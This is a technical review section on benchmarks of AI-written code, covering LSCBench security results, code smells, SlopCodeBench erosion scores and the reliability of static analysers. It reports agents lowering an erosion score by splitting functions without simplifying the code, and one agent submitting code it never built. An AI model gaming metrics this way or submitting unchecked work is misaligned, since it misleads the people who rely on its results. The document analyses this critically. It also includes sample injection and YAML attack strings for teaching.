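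Fable 5.1 produced 156 working patches, 67 of them secure. A reviewer without the hidden tests would have to read all 156 to find the secure ones. Haynes calculates that this would cost $7,800, at half an hour per patch and $100 an hour, while running the model cost $672.

### How LSCBench checks its tests

The Last Secure Code Benchmark (LSCBench), which Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, covers more languages than SusVibes and varies how much code the agent has to write. It contains 150 vulnerability scenarios in Java, C, C++, JavaScript, Python, PHP and Go. Of these, 115 come from publicly documented vulnerabilities. Five security experts built the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their companies' own software.

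Each of the 150 scenarios becomes three separate tasks, for 450 in total. In a function task, the agent fills in the functions that contained the flaw, which average 155 lines. In a file task, it writes the affected files, which average 1,782 lines. In a repository task, it rebuilds a larger part of the project, averaging 4,120 lines. This part includes all of the project's source code in only 68 scenarios, because many projects were too large.

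The model Qwen3.8-Max wrote the specifications from the vulnerable code without seeing the fix. A second pass, with access to the fix, removed statements that required the flaw or hinted at the fix. The experts then checked every clause. The agents had no internet access, and Wu and colleagues had removed the projects' change histories.

Many of the security tests that came with the public vulnerabilities searched the source code for certain words, so an agent could have passed some of them by adding a comment. Wu and colleagues replaced them with tests that attack the running program, then checked the new tests on four versions of the code:

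| Version of the code | Functional tests must | Security tests must |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable original | Pass | Fail |
| Fixed | Pass | Pass |
| Vulnerable, with the fix pasted in as comments | (no requirement) | Fail |
| Nothing written | Fail | Fail |

The last check flagged eight of 762 candidate tasks. In most of these, the program could not start without the missing code, so the attacks failed and the empty answer passed as secure. Wu and colleagues removed those tasks.

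These controls are the benchmark's main strength because they show that every task has a secure solution and that the tests can distinguish the known flaw from the known fix. The tests might still reject a secure solution that differs from the known fix.

### Results for six agents

GPT-5.6-Sol ran in Codex and the other five models in Claude Code, all at their highest reasoning settings. Each attempted every task once.

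| Model | Functional tests passed | Joint score | Working solutions that were secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

Of GPT-5.6-Sol's 450 solutions, 401 (89.1%) worked and 111 (24.7%) both worked and were secure, so about 28% of its working solutions were secure. Kimi-K3 produced the most working solutions but the fewest secure ones.

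A model that secured one task often failed to secure the other two from the same scenario. Fable 5 secured all three in 18 of the 150 scenarios (12%), and Kimi-K3 did so in three. The models also differed in which tasks they secured. Of the 450 tasks, 198 (44%) were secured by at least one of the six models, but only 19 were secured by all six. Having a second model review the first one's code might therefore help, although Wu and colleagues did not test this.

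### Which weaknesses the agents avoided

The kind of weakness made far more difference than the choice of model. This table pools all six:

| Weakness family | Scenarios | Joint score | Working solutions that were secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% | 44.2% |
| Paths and files | 24 | 24.3% | 27.2% |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Deserialization | 7 | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% | 19.9% |
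| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% | 0.8% |

With eight scenarios, three tasks each and six models, there were 144 attempts at the information-exposure tasks. The 0.7% is a single success.

Wu and colleagues' explanation for the pattern is that a memory check is usually part of writing the code well. In one task from the image library libheif, the agent had to write code that follows a list of references, which could be empty. The code from five of the six models stopped if the list was empty, which also prevented the attack. GPT-5.6-Sol's code read the first item without checking and crashed. The explanation also fits the relatively high share of secure solutions in SecureVibeBench, where all the tasks involve memory errors.

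Other defenses depend on how people will use the software. In a task from LocalAI, the agent had to write a function that fetches whatever an address points to, including files on the server's disk. All six models wrote code that would read any file on the machine. The real fix checks that the file is in LocalAI's model folder, a restriction that wasn't in the specification.

The same explanation fits syft, a tool that lists a program's components. The missing code held a password among other settings, and all six models let the tool print it in reports that users publish. The specification may have encouraged this mistake, because it included this group of settings in the reports without specifying how to label each field. An experienced developer should still notice a password, but the task measures attention to an unstated rule as much as knowledge of security.

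Results also varied within families. Agents avoided operating-system command injection in about 35% of attempts, often by passing the arguments as a list, as in the hysteria2 correction. They avoided code injection, where an attacker's text runs as part of the program, in only 5%. Joint scores by language ranged from 10% for PHP to 30% for C, largely because the languages had different mixes of weaknesses.

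### A YAML import that ran the attacker's code

One deserialization task shows how an agent can work carefully on functionality and still miss an attack. The agent had to rebuild part of a Java program that exports settings as a ZIP archive of YAML files and imports them again. The specification required parsing each file as YAML but left the parser settings open.

Kimi-K3 read eleven related files, wrote a 207-line class and compiled it. It then wrote its own tests, noticed that a corrupt archive was reported as a successful import of nothing, and fixed that. In the end all 33 of its own checks passed, and so did all 14 hidden functional tests. But it parsed the files with the default settings of the SnakeYAML library:

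```java
new Yaml().load(text)
```

With these settings, the text of a file can name any Java class, and the library will create an object of that class. A simplified version of one attack is:

```yaml
!!java.io.FileWriter ["marker.txt"]
```

Creating a `FileWriter` also creates a file, so anyone who can upload an archive can write to the server's disk. All four hidden attacks worked, including one that made the server contact another machine. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's `SafeConstructor`, which rejects such instructions, and passed both sets of tests. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 used the same approach as Kimi-K3.

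DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version did not compile because it called `nextEntry()`, a method that does not exist. Of the six programs, only this one would count as a hallucination under the narrow definitions, and compiling it would have revealed the mistake. The model tried to build the project, but the build stopped for lack of internet access before it reached the faulty line, and the model submitted the code anyway. Kimi-K3's flaw is more dangerous because ordinary use would not reveal it.

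### More code, more steps and a reminder

Agents were less likely to succeed when they had to write more code, but their code was not consistently less secure. GPT-5.6-Sol's functional pass rate fell from 94.0% on function tasks to 84.7% on repository tasks, while its joint score rose from 20.0% to 30.7%. The joint score rose for three models and fell for three, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which dropped from 22.7% to 16.0%, although Wu and colleagues write that it was flat or rising for every model. Among working solutions, the share that were secure stayed about level or rose for all six. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code is more likely to copy the vulnerable design around it.

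Taking more turns did not help much either. Fable 5 had the highest joint score and used the fewest turns, about half as many as Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3. Models differ in many other ways, so comparing solutions from the same model is more informative. Secure solutions usually took about as many turns as insecure ones from the same model, which suggests that the agents seldom reached a secure solution by finding and repairing a flaw later.

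Reminding the models about security had a much larger effect. Wu and colleagues reran four of them with one sentence added to every task, asking for code that was also secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Joint score without reminder | With reminder | Change in functional pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
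| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

With the reminder, more than half of GPT-5.6-Sol's working solutions were secure. Three of the models could therefore avoid many of these flaws but did so only when reminded. Their security rates for deserialization, path handling and memory safety rose to about 50%, while those for information exposure and request forgery stayed among the lowest. A general reminder does not specify which data is secret or which addresses are off limits.

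Earlier experiments found less benefit from security reminders than LSCBench did. In 2021, asking Copilot for secure code did not help. In SusVibes, telling Claude 4 Sonnet which kind of weakness to avoid raised its joint score only from 11.8% to 15.1%, or from 22 tasks to 28. The agents that scored 11.8% had already received a general instruction to consider security, so this comparison understates the value of a reminder. The models in LSCBench were also about a year newer.

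### Why the failures differed

The experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model, 120 in all. Kimi-K3 tended to leave out anything the specification did not mention. GLM-5.3 often allowed an action by default when the specification was unclear. Qwen3.8-Max failed mostly because its programs froze or ran far too slowly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made basic mistakes and sometimes submitted code it had never built successfully.

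GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. Fable 5's scores offer some support for this. Its joint score was 34% on the Java tasks, which came from flaws in private software, but about 22% on the others. The Java tasks were not simply easier, since the other five models did worse on them than on the rest. Some of Fable 5's other failures occurred because Anthropic's safety filters stopped the attempt, so they are weak evidence of how well the model writes code.

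Twenty cases per model are enough to suggest explanations but too few to measure how common each one is, and Wu and colleagues give no counts.

### How far the results apply

The LSCBench result does not mean that three quarters of everyday AI-written code is vulnerable, because every task, like Pearce and colleagues' scenarios, contains an opening for a serious flaw. Wu and colleagues also deliberately favored the harder public vulnerabilities, with larger fixes and larger projects. Estimating how common vulnerabilities are in practice requires a sample of ordinary software, such as the 9,041 applications collected for *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026).

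Scores can depend more on the choice of tasks than on the choice of model. GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Max had joint scores between 16% and 22% on LSCBench. In Kadam's tests, the group of open-weight models that included these three scored between 57% and 69% on CWEval's short programs.

The joint score is an imperfect measure even of its own tasks. The security tests cover only the flaw that the scenario is built around, so a program that passes may have others. A reasonable design can also fail because it conflicts with an unstated rule, as in the syft task.

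Each model attempted each task only once. If the 450 tasks were independent, a score of 25% would have a margin of error of about four points. Because the tasks come in related groups of three, the margin could be as high as seven points. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol differ by only two tasks, too small a gap to show which is safer.

Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which develops Qwen3.8-Max. That model helped write the tests and all the specifications. Wu and colleagues see no sign that this gave it an advantage, since it finished in the middle of the group. It could still have had a small advantage, but the controls and the expert review make a large one less likely.

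The results will also go out of date quickly. On Endor Labs' leaderboard, the share of working solutions that were secure rose from 32% for Fable 5 to 43% for Fable 5.1, and from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 42% for GPT-6 Astra. LSCBench tested only the older model in each pair, and the newer ones would probably score higher.

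## Code smells: redundant, tangled and overlong code

A code smell is only a hint that something may be wrong with the code. Kent Beck coined the term, and Martin Fowler's book *Refactoring* (1999) made it popular. Long functions, for example, are worth a second look, though some are clear. A security test can't find smells by attacking the code, as it can with an unsafe query.

The paper *LLM Code Smells* uses its title phrase for poor practices in human-written software that calls a language model, such as not specifying the model version. That work is separate from research on smells in code that a model writes.

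### Common kinds

Six kinds of smell are common in generated code:

- Dead or unused code, such as the log counter's unreachable branch, a variable that nothing reads, or an empty class.
- Duplicated code. Anyone who fixes a mistake in one copy has to find and fix the others.
- Overlong functions, which do several jobs at once, so that a change to one job can break another.
- Deep nesting, with conditions inside loops inside other conditions. The reader has to keep all of them in mind.
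- Catch-all error handling, which treats every failure alike.
- Outdated interfaces, which still work but may disappear. Python's `datetime.utcnow()`, for example, has been deprecated since version 3.12.

Catch-all error handling can look like careful programming:

```python
try:
    settings = load_settings(path)
except Exception:
    settings = {}
```

The author probably meant the second branch to handle a missing file, but it also runs if the file contains a typo, the disk fails, or somebody later misspells a name inside `load_settings`. Each time, the program continues without its settings and shows no error message. Tests with a valid file and with no file would both pass.

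### Two measures of complexity

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is one more than the number of decision points in a function, such as `if` statements and loops. It equals the number of independent paths through the function, so it roughly indicates how many tests the function needs.

Cognitive complexity is a newer measure from the software company Sonar, and is meant to reflect how hard code is to follow. Each decision point adds 1, plus another 1 for every level of nesting around it. These two functions do the same thing:

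```python
def can_post_nested(user):
    if user.active:
        if user.verified:
            if not user.banned:
                return True
    return False

def can_post_flat(user):
    if not user.active:
        return False
    if not user.verified:
        return False
    if user.banned:
        return False
    return True
```

The nested and flat versions both have three decision points, so both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. The nested version has a cognitive complexity of 6 because its conditions add 1, 2 and 3, while the flat version has a cognitive complexity of 3 because each condition adds 1.

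The log counter scores 5 on both measures. Deleting its unused branch would lower both scores to 4, but so would deleting a branch that the program needs. Neither measure can detect dead code or duplication.

### Sonar's study of Java programs

In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), three Sonar employees ran SonarQube, a static analyser the company sells, on Java programs written by Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and OpenCoder-8B. Each model attempted the same 4,442 tasks. SonarQube applied about 550 rules and reported 28,339 issues. For every model, 90% to 93% of the issues were code smells, 5% to 8% were bugs and about 2% were vulnerabilities.

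These are shares of issues, so they don't mean that 2% of the programs were vulnerable. The Sonar researchers take the similar mix across models as a sign that the models share weaknesses. But the mix also depends on the analyser's rules. Their appendix lists more than 100 rules for smells, fewer than 50 for bugs and fewer than 20 for vulnerabilities. An analyser with mostly smell rules will probably report mostly smells in anyone's code, and the study had no human-written programs for comparison.

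Dead, unused or redundant code made up 15% of the smells in Claude Sonnet 4's programs and 43% in OpenCoder's. Empty classes were a large part of this category. SonarQube flagged 661 of them in OpenCoder's code and 531 in GPT-4o's. The prompts asked for code that compiles, so some may stand in for classes that a task mentioned but did not supply. Outdated interfaces accounted for 2% to 4% of each model's smells. SonarQube flagged 422 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's methods for high cognitive complexity, compared with 112 of GPT-4o's.

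The category names can mislead. "Exception-handling smell" accounts for less than 0.1% of the smells, but that figure leaves out a common error-handling problem that Sonar counted under design practices. For three of the models, one of the most frequent issues was code that reports a failure with a general-purpose exception, which gives the rest of the program little information about what went wrong.

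SonarQube checked 4,442 programs from each model and found 54 unclosed resources in Claude Sonnet 4's programs, 50 in Llama's and 25 in GPT-4o's. It rates these bugs "Blocker", its highest severity. The Sonar researchers warn that the share of Blocker bugs nearly doubled between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, from 7.1% to 13.7%. The newer model had about 58 Blocker bugs, so unclosed resources explain most of the increase. SonarQube also found 29 hard-coded passwords in Llama's programs, or fewer than one per 150 programs, and 20 each in Claude Sonnet 4's and GPT-4o's.

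### How the choice of denominator changes the ranking

The Sonar study's best-known figures are its "issues per passing task", which range from 1.45 for OpenCoder to 2.11 for Claude Sonnet 4. The study interprets them as the number of defects that remain in programs that pass their tests, but the arithmetic shows that they also include issues in programs that failed. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 77.04% of its tests, and 77.04% of 4,442 tasks is 3,422. Dividing all 7,225 of its issues by 3,422 gives 2.11.

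The 7,225 issues include those in programs that failed, so the study does not show how many issues the passing programs contained. The result would still have been 2.11 if every issue had been in a failing program. The figure of 3,422 is also an estimate, because Sonar ran tests on only two of its three sets of tasks and applied the pass rate to all of them.

Dividing by the number of tasks or by the number of lines avoids this problem, but the two calculations rank the models in opposite orders:

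| Model | Tests passed | Lines per task | Issues per task | Issues per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 83 | 1.63 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 65 | 1.48 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 47 | 1.23 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 44 | 1.16 | 26.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 27 | 0.88 | 32.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the most issues per task but the fewest per line, because it wrote three times as much code as OpenCoder. The per-line figure is fairer if the extra code handles cases that the shorter programs don't handle, but padding would lower that figure without removing any issues.

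The study concludes that test performance and code quality are not correlated. In this table, though, models that passed more tests consistently had more issues per task and fewer issues per line. Five models are too few to establish either trend.

Total complexity also depends on how much code a model writes. Claude Sonnet 4's code had more than four times the total cyclomatic complexity of OpenCoder's, but that total was spread over 46,235 functions. The average function scored 1.8, compared with 2.3 for OpenCoder.

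Sonar benefits commercially from the study's conclusion that teams need static analysis, and Kadam classes the study as grey literature, with weaker guarantees than independent research. The models are also old and far from the current frontier.

### Single tasks: newer models and human code

In Kadam's tests of current models, maintainability rose with general capability, but picking the model with the cleanest code is still not easy. *PreMaQ* (2026) compared four models on 2,695 tasks and found that neither size nor test results identified the model with the most maintainable code. For 57% of the tasks, at least two models produced working solutions, and these often differed considerably in quality.

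The length of generated code varies between models. In *Looks Right, Works Right* (2026), a benchmark in which models build 29 mobile apps, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1,441 lines per app and GPT-5 averaged 668. Opus's apps matched the intended designs best, so some of the extra lines may have been useful.

Studies disagree on whether LLM solutions to single tasks have more smells than human ones. Kadam cites a study by Paul and colleagues in which Java code from four models had more smells than professionally written solutions, and the gap was larger for harder tasks. Dong (2025), in *Code Quality of Open-Source LLM*, found the opposite for three small open models writing Python. Their programs averaged 1.77 smells, compared with 4.27 for the human solutions.

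Dong's totals mix very different problems. The human solutions mostly broke style conventions, while the models' programs often used undefined variables, which most programmers would call a bug. Some of the undefined-variable warnings may be false, because certain tasks assume that the rest of the project defines the variable.

### Agents that extend their own code

Code smells cause harm when someone has to change the program, and a single task ends before that happens. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each of its 36 problems into three to eight stages, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, a coding agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives new requirements and has to extend its own code. It keeps the files but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out the design from the code.

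One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole program has to rewrite much of it later. The instructions specify only the program's external behavior and the agent cannot see the tests, so it has to work out a good internal design without help from either.

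The benchmark measures two kinds of decline. The first is structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that is concentrated in complex functions. Each function gets a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 12, and two functions of 25 lines each with a complexity of 4. Their masses are 120, 20 and 20, so erosion is 120/160, or 0.75.

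The second measure is verbosity, the share of lines that either duplicate the structure of other code or match one of 137 rules for wasteful patterns. Orlanski and colleagues based these rules on code they had seen, accepted good practice and common complaints on social media. One of the rules on the benchmark's public leaderboard flags loops over `range(len(...))`, so it would catch the slow duplicate checker.

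Verbosity scores depend heavily on the list of rules. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard uses a different list from the paper and gives Claude Opus 4.7 a verbosity of 0.36, while the paper gives 0.48. Scores are comparable only within the same version.

### How the code declined

Orlanski and colleagues asked 15 models to write programs that fully meet the specification and told them, "That is all you need to do." No agent completed any problem without failing a test. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%).

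Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts, and verbosity during 75.5%. On average, the number of functions per program with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69. The share of duplicated code roughly doubled while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed, so the increase in verbosity came mainly from duplication.

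One of Claude Opus 4.7's programs, a command-line tool for managing computing resources, shows how this happens. In the first version, the `main` function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, `main` had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the library call with its own loop, which handled seven options with two branches each, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. All seven pairs followed the same pattern, so a single helper function could have replaced them.

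### Comparison with human repositories

To find out whether this is normal, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories. They sampled up to 30 commits from each, 13,667 in all.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Increase in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
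| Increase in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as the code in the 473 repositories, only 18 of which were more verbose than the average agent program. Popularity made little difference to erosion, which averaged 0.33 in hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 in projects with more than 10,000. Some of the newer commits may contain AI-written code, but this can't have affected the comparison much, because median verbosity rose only slightly after ChatGPT's release, from 0.155 to 0.166.

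The levels are easier to compare than the rates of increase because the steps differ. An agent's step is a checkpoint that adds a major feature to a small program, while a repository's step is the gap between two sampled commits, which may change only a tiny part of a large project. Human projects became more verbose nearly as often as the agents' programs, though usually by less.

Even the levels are not quite comparable. In a small program, one tangled function can account for most of the complexity, whereas a large project has thousands of other functions to dilute it. The repositories contain maintained software, while most of the agents' programs failed at least one test. The agents were also told that they only needed to meet the specification, an instruction few human maintainers receive.

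### What quality instructions changed

Instructions about quality greatly affected the scores. In a second experiment, Orlanski and colleagues gave three of the models an "anti-slop" prompt that asked for clean code and listed things to avoid, including heavy nesting, long chains of conditions, unusual defensive checks and variables used only once.

| Model | Erosion | With prompt | Verbosity | With prompt | Checkpoints passed | With prompt |
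|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

When prompted to write clean code, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 produced code with erosion below the human average of 0.34, and GPT-5.5's verbosity was close to the human figure of 0.19. The finding that agents' code is twice as eroded as human code therefore applies to agents that were not asked for clean code.

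Part of the improvement may be superficial, because the prompt names some of the patterns that the verbosity rules penalize. The programs' quality still declined from one checkpoint to the next, except for GPT-5.4's, which improved slightly. The programs started at a better level, but those that declined might still end up in poor shape if the project were long enough.

GPT-5.5 passed 18 checkpoints with the prompt and 29 without it. Attending to style may have lowered the number passed, but each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain some of the gap. A different prompt, which told the agent to plan first and tidy up afterwards, reduced erosion less and lowered the share of checkpoints passed for all three models. The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average.

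Quality instructions have had weaker or opposite effects on single tasks. Dong found that simple instructions reduced smell density by 7% to 15%, while asking the models to criticize and revise their own code increased it. In Kadam's tests, analysers reported more maintainability issues for every model when the prompt asked for quality, and complexity was almost unchanged. A short function leaves little room for the sprawling designs that the anti-slop prompt prevents, which may explain the difference.

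### Newer agents and a score that splitting can lower

The newest model on Snorkel AI's leaderboard is GPT-5.5. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four later models on 35 of the 36 problems, though none of the four is its developer's strongest. Each agent received a message whenever it changed its code. In one condition, the message was a general reminder with no measurements. In another, it also listed all changed functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 6 and asked the agent to simplify them.

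With the reminder alone, average erosion at the final checkpoint was 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.43 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash and 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. The reminder itself had lowered the scores by 0.13 to 0.38, so without any message Haiku would have scored about 0.43 and Luna more than 0.8. The older models, which ran in different agent programs, averaged 0.49 to 0.76 over all their checkpoints. Newer models of this class therefore do not clearly avoid the problem without such a message.

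With the list of complex functions, erosion fell almost to zero for all four models, but an agent can lower the score without making the program any simpler. In the three-function example above, splitting the large function into two with complexities of 6 and 7 would reduce erosion from 0.75 to 0, although the program would make the same decisions as before.

Chapados and colleagues checked for this by merging functions used only once back into the code that called them. For DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained. The agents did remove some complexity, since total branching in these three models' programs fell by 14% to 21%. Splitting code can also help a reader if each part has a clear purpose and a good name, but the erosion score measures neither.

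Simpler structure did not make the programs more correct. When the agents received both the complexity list and a report on untested lines, the share of hidden tests they passed fell by 1.7 percentage points on average. This is within the margin of error, though one statistical analysis suggests a small loss.

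## How reliable the detectors are

A detector can flag sound code, which is a false alarm, or overlook a real defect. Precision is the share of flagged programs that really have the defect, and recall is the share of defective programs that the detector flags. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are vulnerable and two analysers check all 100:

| | Analyser A | Analyser B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs it flags | 38 | 10 |
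| Vulnerable programs among them | 16 | 8 |
| Precision | 16/38 = 42% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Recall | 16/20 = 80% | 8/20 = 40% |

A researcher who counts every flagged program as vulnerable would report a rate of 38% with A and 10% with B, although the true rate is 20%. Both tools could still be useful, A to a team that can check every warning by hand and B to a team with time to check only a few.

### How static analysers work and err

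Bandit turns a Python program into a tree of calls, strings and other elements, and compares each element with a list of risky patterns. *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues, 2023) quotes its warning for a query that inserts a table name into SQL text: "Possible SQL injection vector through string-based query construction." The log counter's query fits this pattern. The corrected data-formulator query also fits because it still inserts a variable into SQL text, although it is safe because it first checks the table name against a list. Semgrep, which *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) describes as a lightweight pattern matcher, works on the same kind of tree in many languages. Pattern matchers have trouble detecting missing defenses because a forgotten login check, for example, leaves no risky line to match.

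CodeQL can also follow data through a program. As *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) explains, it converts the source code into a database that includes a map of how data flows, and then runs a query for each kind of weakness. The technique for finding injection is called taint analysis:

1. Mark each place where untrusted data enters, such as a field in a web request.
2. Follow the data through assignments and function calls.
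3. Stop if the data passes through a step that makes it safe, such as conversion to a number.
4. Report a weakness if the data reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a database command.

On a website, the log counter's path would run from the web request to `username`, then to `query` and `db.execute`. But if CodeQL receives only the function, it may report nothing because there is no web request to start from. It also misses flaws when its lists of entry points and dangerous operations are incomplete. It raises false alarms when it does not recognize a safety check, or when the program can never follow the path it found. CodeQL also has no query for some weaknesses. *Security of LLM-generated Code* found that it covered only some of the 25 most dangerous kinds of weakness.

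Analysers also find nothing in code they cannot parse, which can make a weak model look safe. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written Python, Java and C functions from open-source projects with versions that three families of models wrote from each function's description. Semgrep flagged 6.7% of Qwen2.5-Coder's C functions and 8.9% of the human ones. However, about 16% of Qwen's answers were empty or invalid, compared with 4% of the human functions. Excluding these raises the rates to 8.0% and 9.3%, which cuts Qwen's apparent advantage from 2.2 to 1.3 percentage points.

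### Disagreement between tools

Alrashedy and colleagues ran Bandit and CodeQL on the same Python code, which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama had written for three sets of prompts. They summarize the result as 28% to 46% of programs flagged by Bandit and 9.1% to 17% by CodeQL. Their detailed figures go higher, to 48.5% for Bandit and 32.2% for CodeQL. On LLMSecEval, a set of 150 prompts, the tools even ranked the models in opposite orders:

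| Model | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.2% | 18.1% |
| CodeLlama | 28.6% | 20.7% |

GPT-4 wrote the least secure code according to Bandit and the most secure according to CodeQL. Without a verified answer for each program, these results can't show which tool was more accurate. The tools probably disagree partly because they count different things as weaknesses. For example, Bandit reports network calls without a timeout as uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400), which was one of the two most common weaknesses on another prompt set. Short functions also give CodeQL few entry points from which to trace data.

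The two rates for GPT-4 almost match those of analysers A and B, so a true rate of 20% would fit them, but so would many others. The general relationship is

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

Two tools ranked the models differently on LLMSecEval. They would have agreed if each tool's precision and recall had been the same for every model, because each tool's reported rates would then have ranked the models correctly. Chance may explain some of the disagreement, since there were only 150 prompts, but another likely reason is that the models make different kinds of mistakes and each tool is better at finding some kinds than others.

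Measuring recall requires code with known flaws. *IRIS* tested CodeQL on 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in real Java projects, and CodeQL detected 27, a recall of 22.5%. The paper's own tool, also called IRIS, uses GPT-4 to identify which library functions bring in untrusted data and which are dangerous if they receive it. It detected 55. The improvement suggests that incomplete lists of these functions caused many of CodeQL's misses, though each tool missed more than half of the vulnerabilities. CodeQL may do better on simple generated programs, because these 120 flaws had already got past the projects' own developers.

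An analyser can also flag vulnerable code for a reason unrelated to the vulnerability. Kadam cites a study of C and C++ projects in which a single analyser gave warnings on 52% of the changes that had introduced a vulnerability, but at least 76% of the warnings were irrelevant to the vulnerability.

A rate from a single tool therefore reflects only what that tool flags. Schreiber and Tippe used CodeQL to get their figure of 12.1% for files crediting an AI tool. If CodeQL's recall on those files was also 22.5%, the true rate would be about 54% if its precision was 100% and about 11% if its precision was 20%. Some researchers count only findings that several tools report, which reduces false alarms but misses more real problems.

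### What security tests fix and what they miss

Because a security test observes behavior, it gives the same verdict on any two programs that behave alike, however differently they are written.

Kadam cites a re-evaluation of methods for making generated code secure, in which static analysers overestimated security by 7 to 21 times. Of the outputs rated secure, 37% to 60% did not work, which static analysis alone would not reveal.

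But a security test covers only the attacks that somebody wrote. Suppose a model "fixes" the log counter by rejecting any name that contains the word OR. The attack `' OR '1'='1` now fails and the test passes. The query is still open to a different attack:

```text
' UNION SELECT 7 --
```

This closes the quoted string, adds a second query that returns 7, and turns the rest of the line into a comment, so the function counts the visits of user 7. Passing the name separately from the query would have stopped both attacks, but both repairs would pass a test suite that includes only the first attack.

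Some tests never attack the program at all. A test for unsafe YAML loading might just search the source code for the name of the safe function:

```python
source = open("settings.py").read()
assert "safe_load" in source
```

The following code passes because of its comment, even though it will run commands hidden in the file:

```python
# safe_load is not needed here
data = yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.UnsafeLoader)
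```

A better test would load a YAML file that tries to create a marker file, then check that the marker file does not exist. LSCBench's developers replaced tests that search for words for this reason.

### Complexity scores and code length

Long functions tend to have more branches, more nesting and more warnings, simply because they contain more code. Improta and colleagues tested whether complexity scores carry any information beyond this. For each group of functions, they measured how closely the scores tracked the number of findings from static analysers, first as they stood and then with code length held constant. These are the results for human-written Java, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

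| Score | Correlation with findings | With length held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | about 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Deepest nesting | about 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Halstead volume | about 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Maintainability index | −0.51 | −0.01 |

Halstead volume is based on counts of operators and the values they act on. The maintainability index combines it with cyclomatic complexity and length, so long code gets a poor score by design. Line count alone had a correlation of 0.55, better than any of the four.

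The remaining correlations may still be inflated. Two of the Java analyser's rules flag high cyclomatic and cognitive complexity, and they produced about 14% of the findings in human code, so the complexity scores were partly being compared with other measures of complexity. With length held constant, no score correlated more strongly than 0.21 with security findings in any language.

Less complex code sometimes had more warnings. Among DeepSeek-Coder's Python programs of similar length, those with lower Halstead volume tended to have more warnings about the design of functions and classes (a correlation of −0.45). Improta and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to write small classes that do almost nothing.

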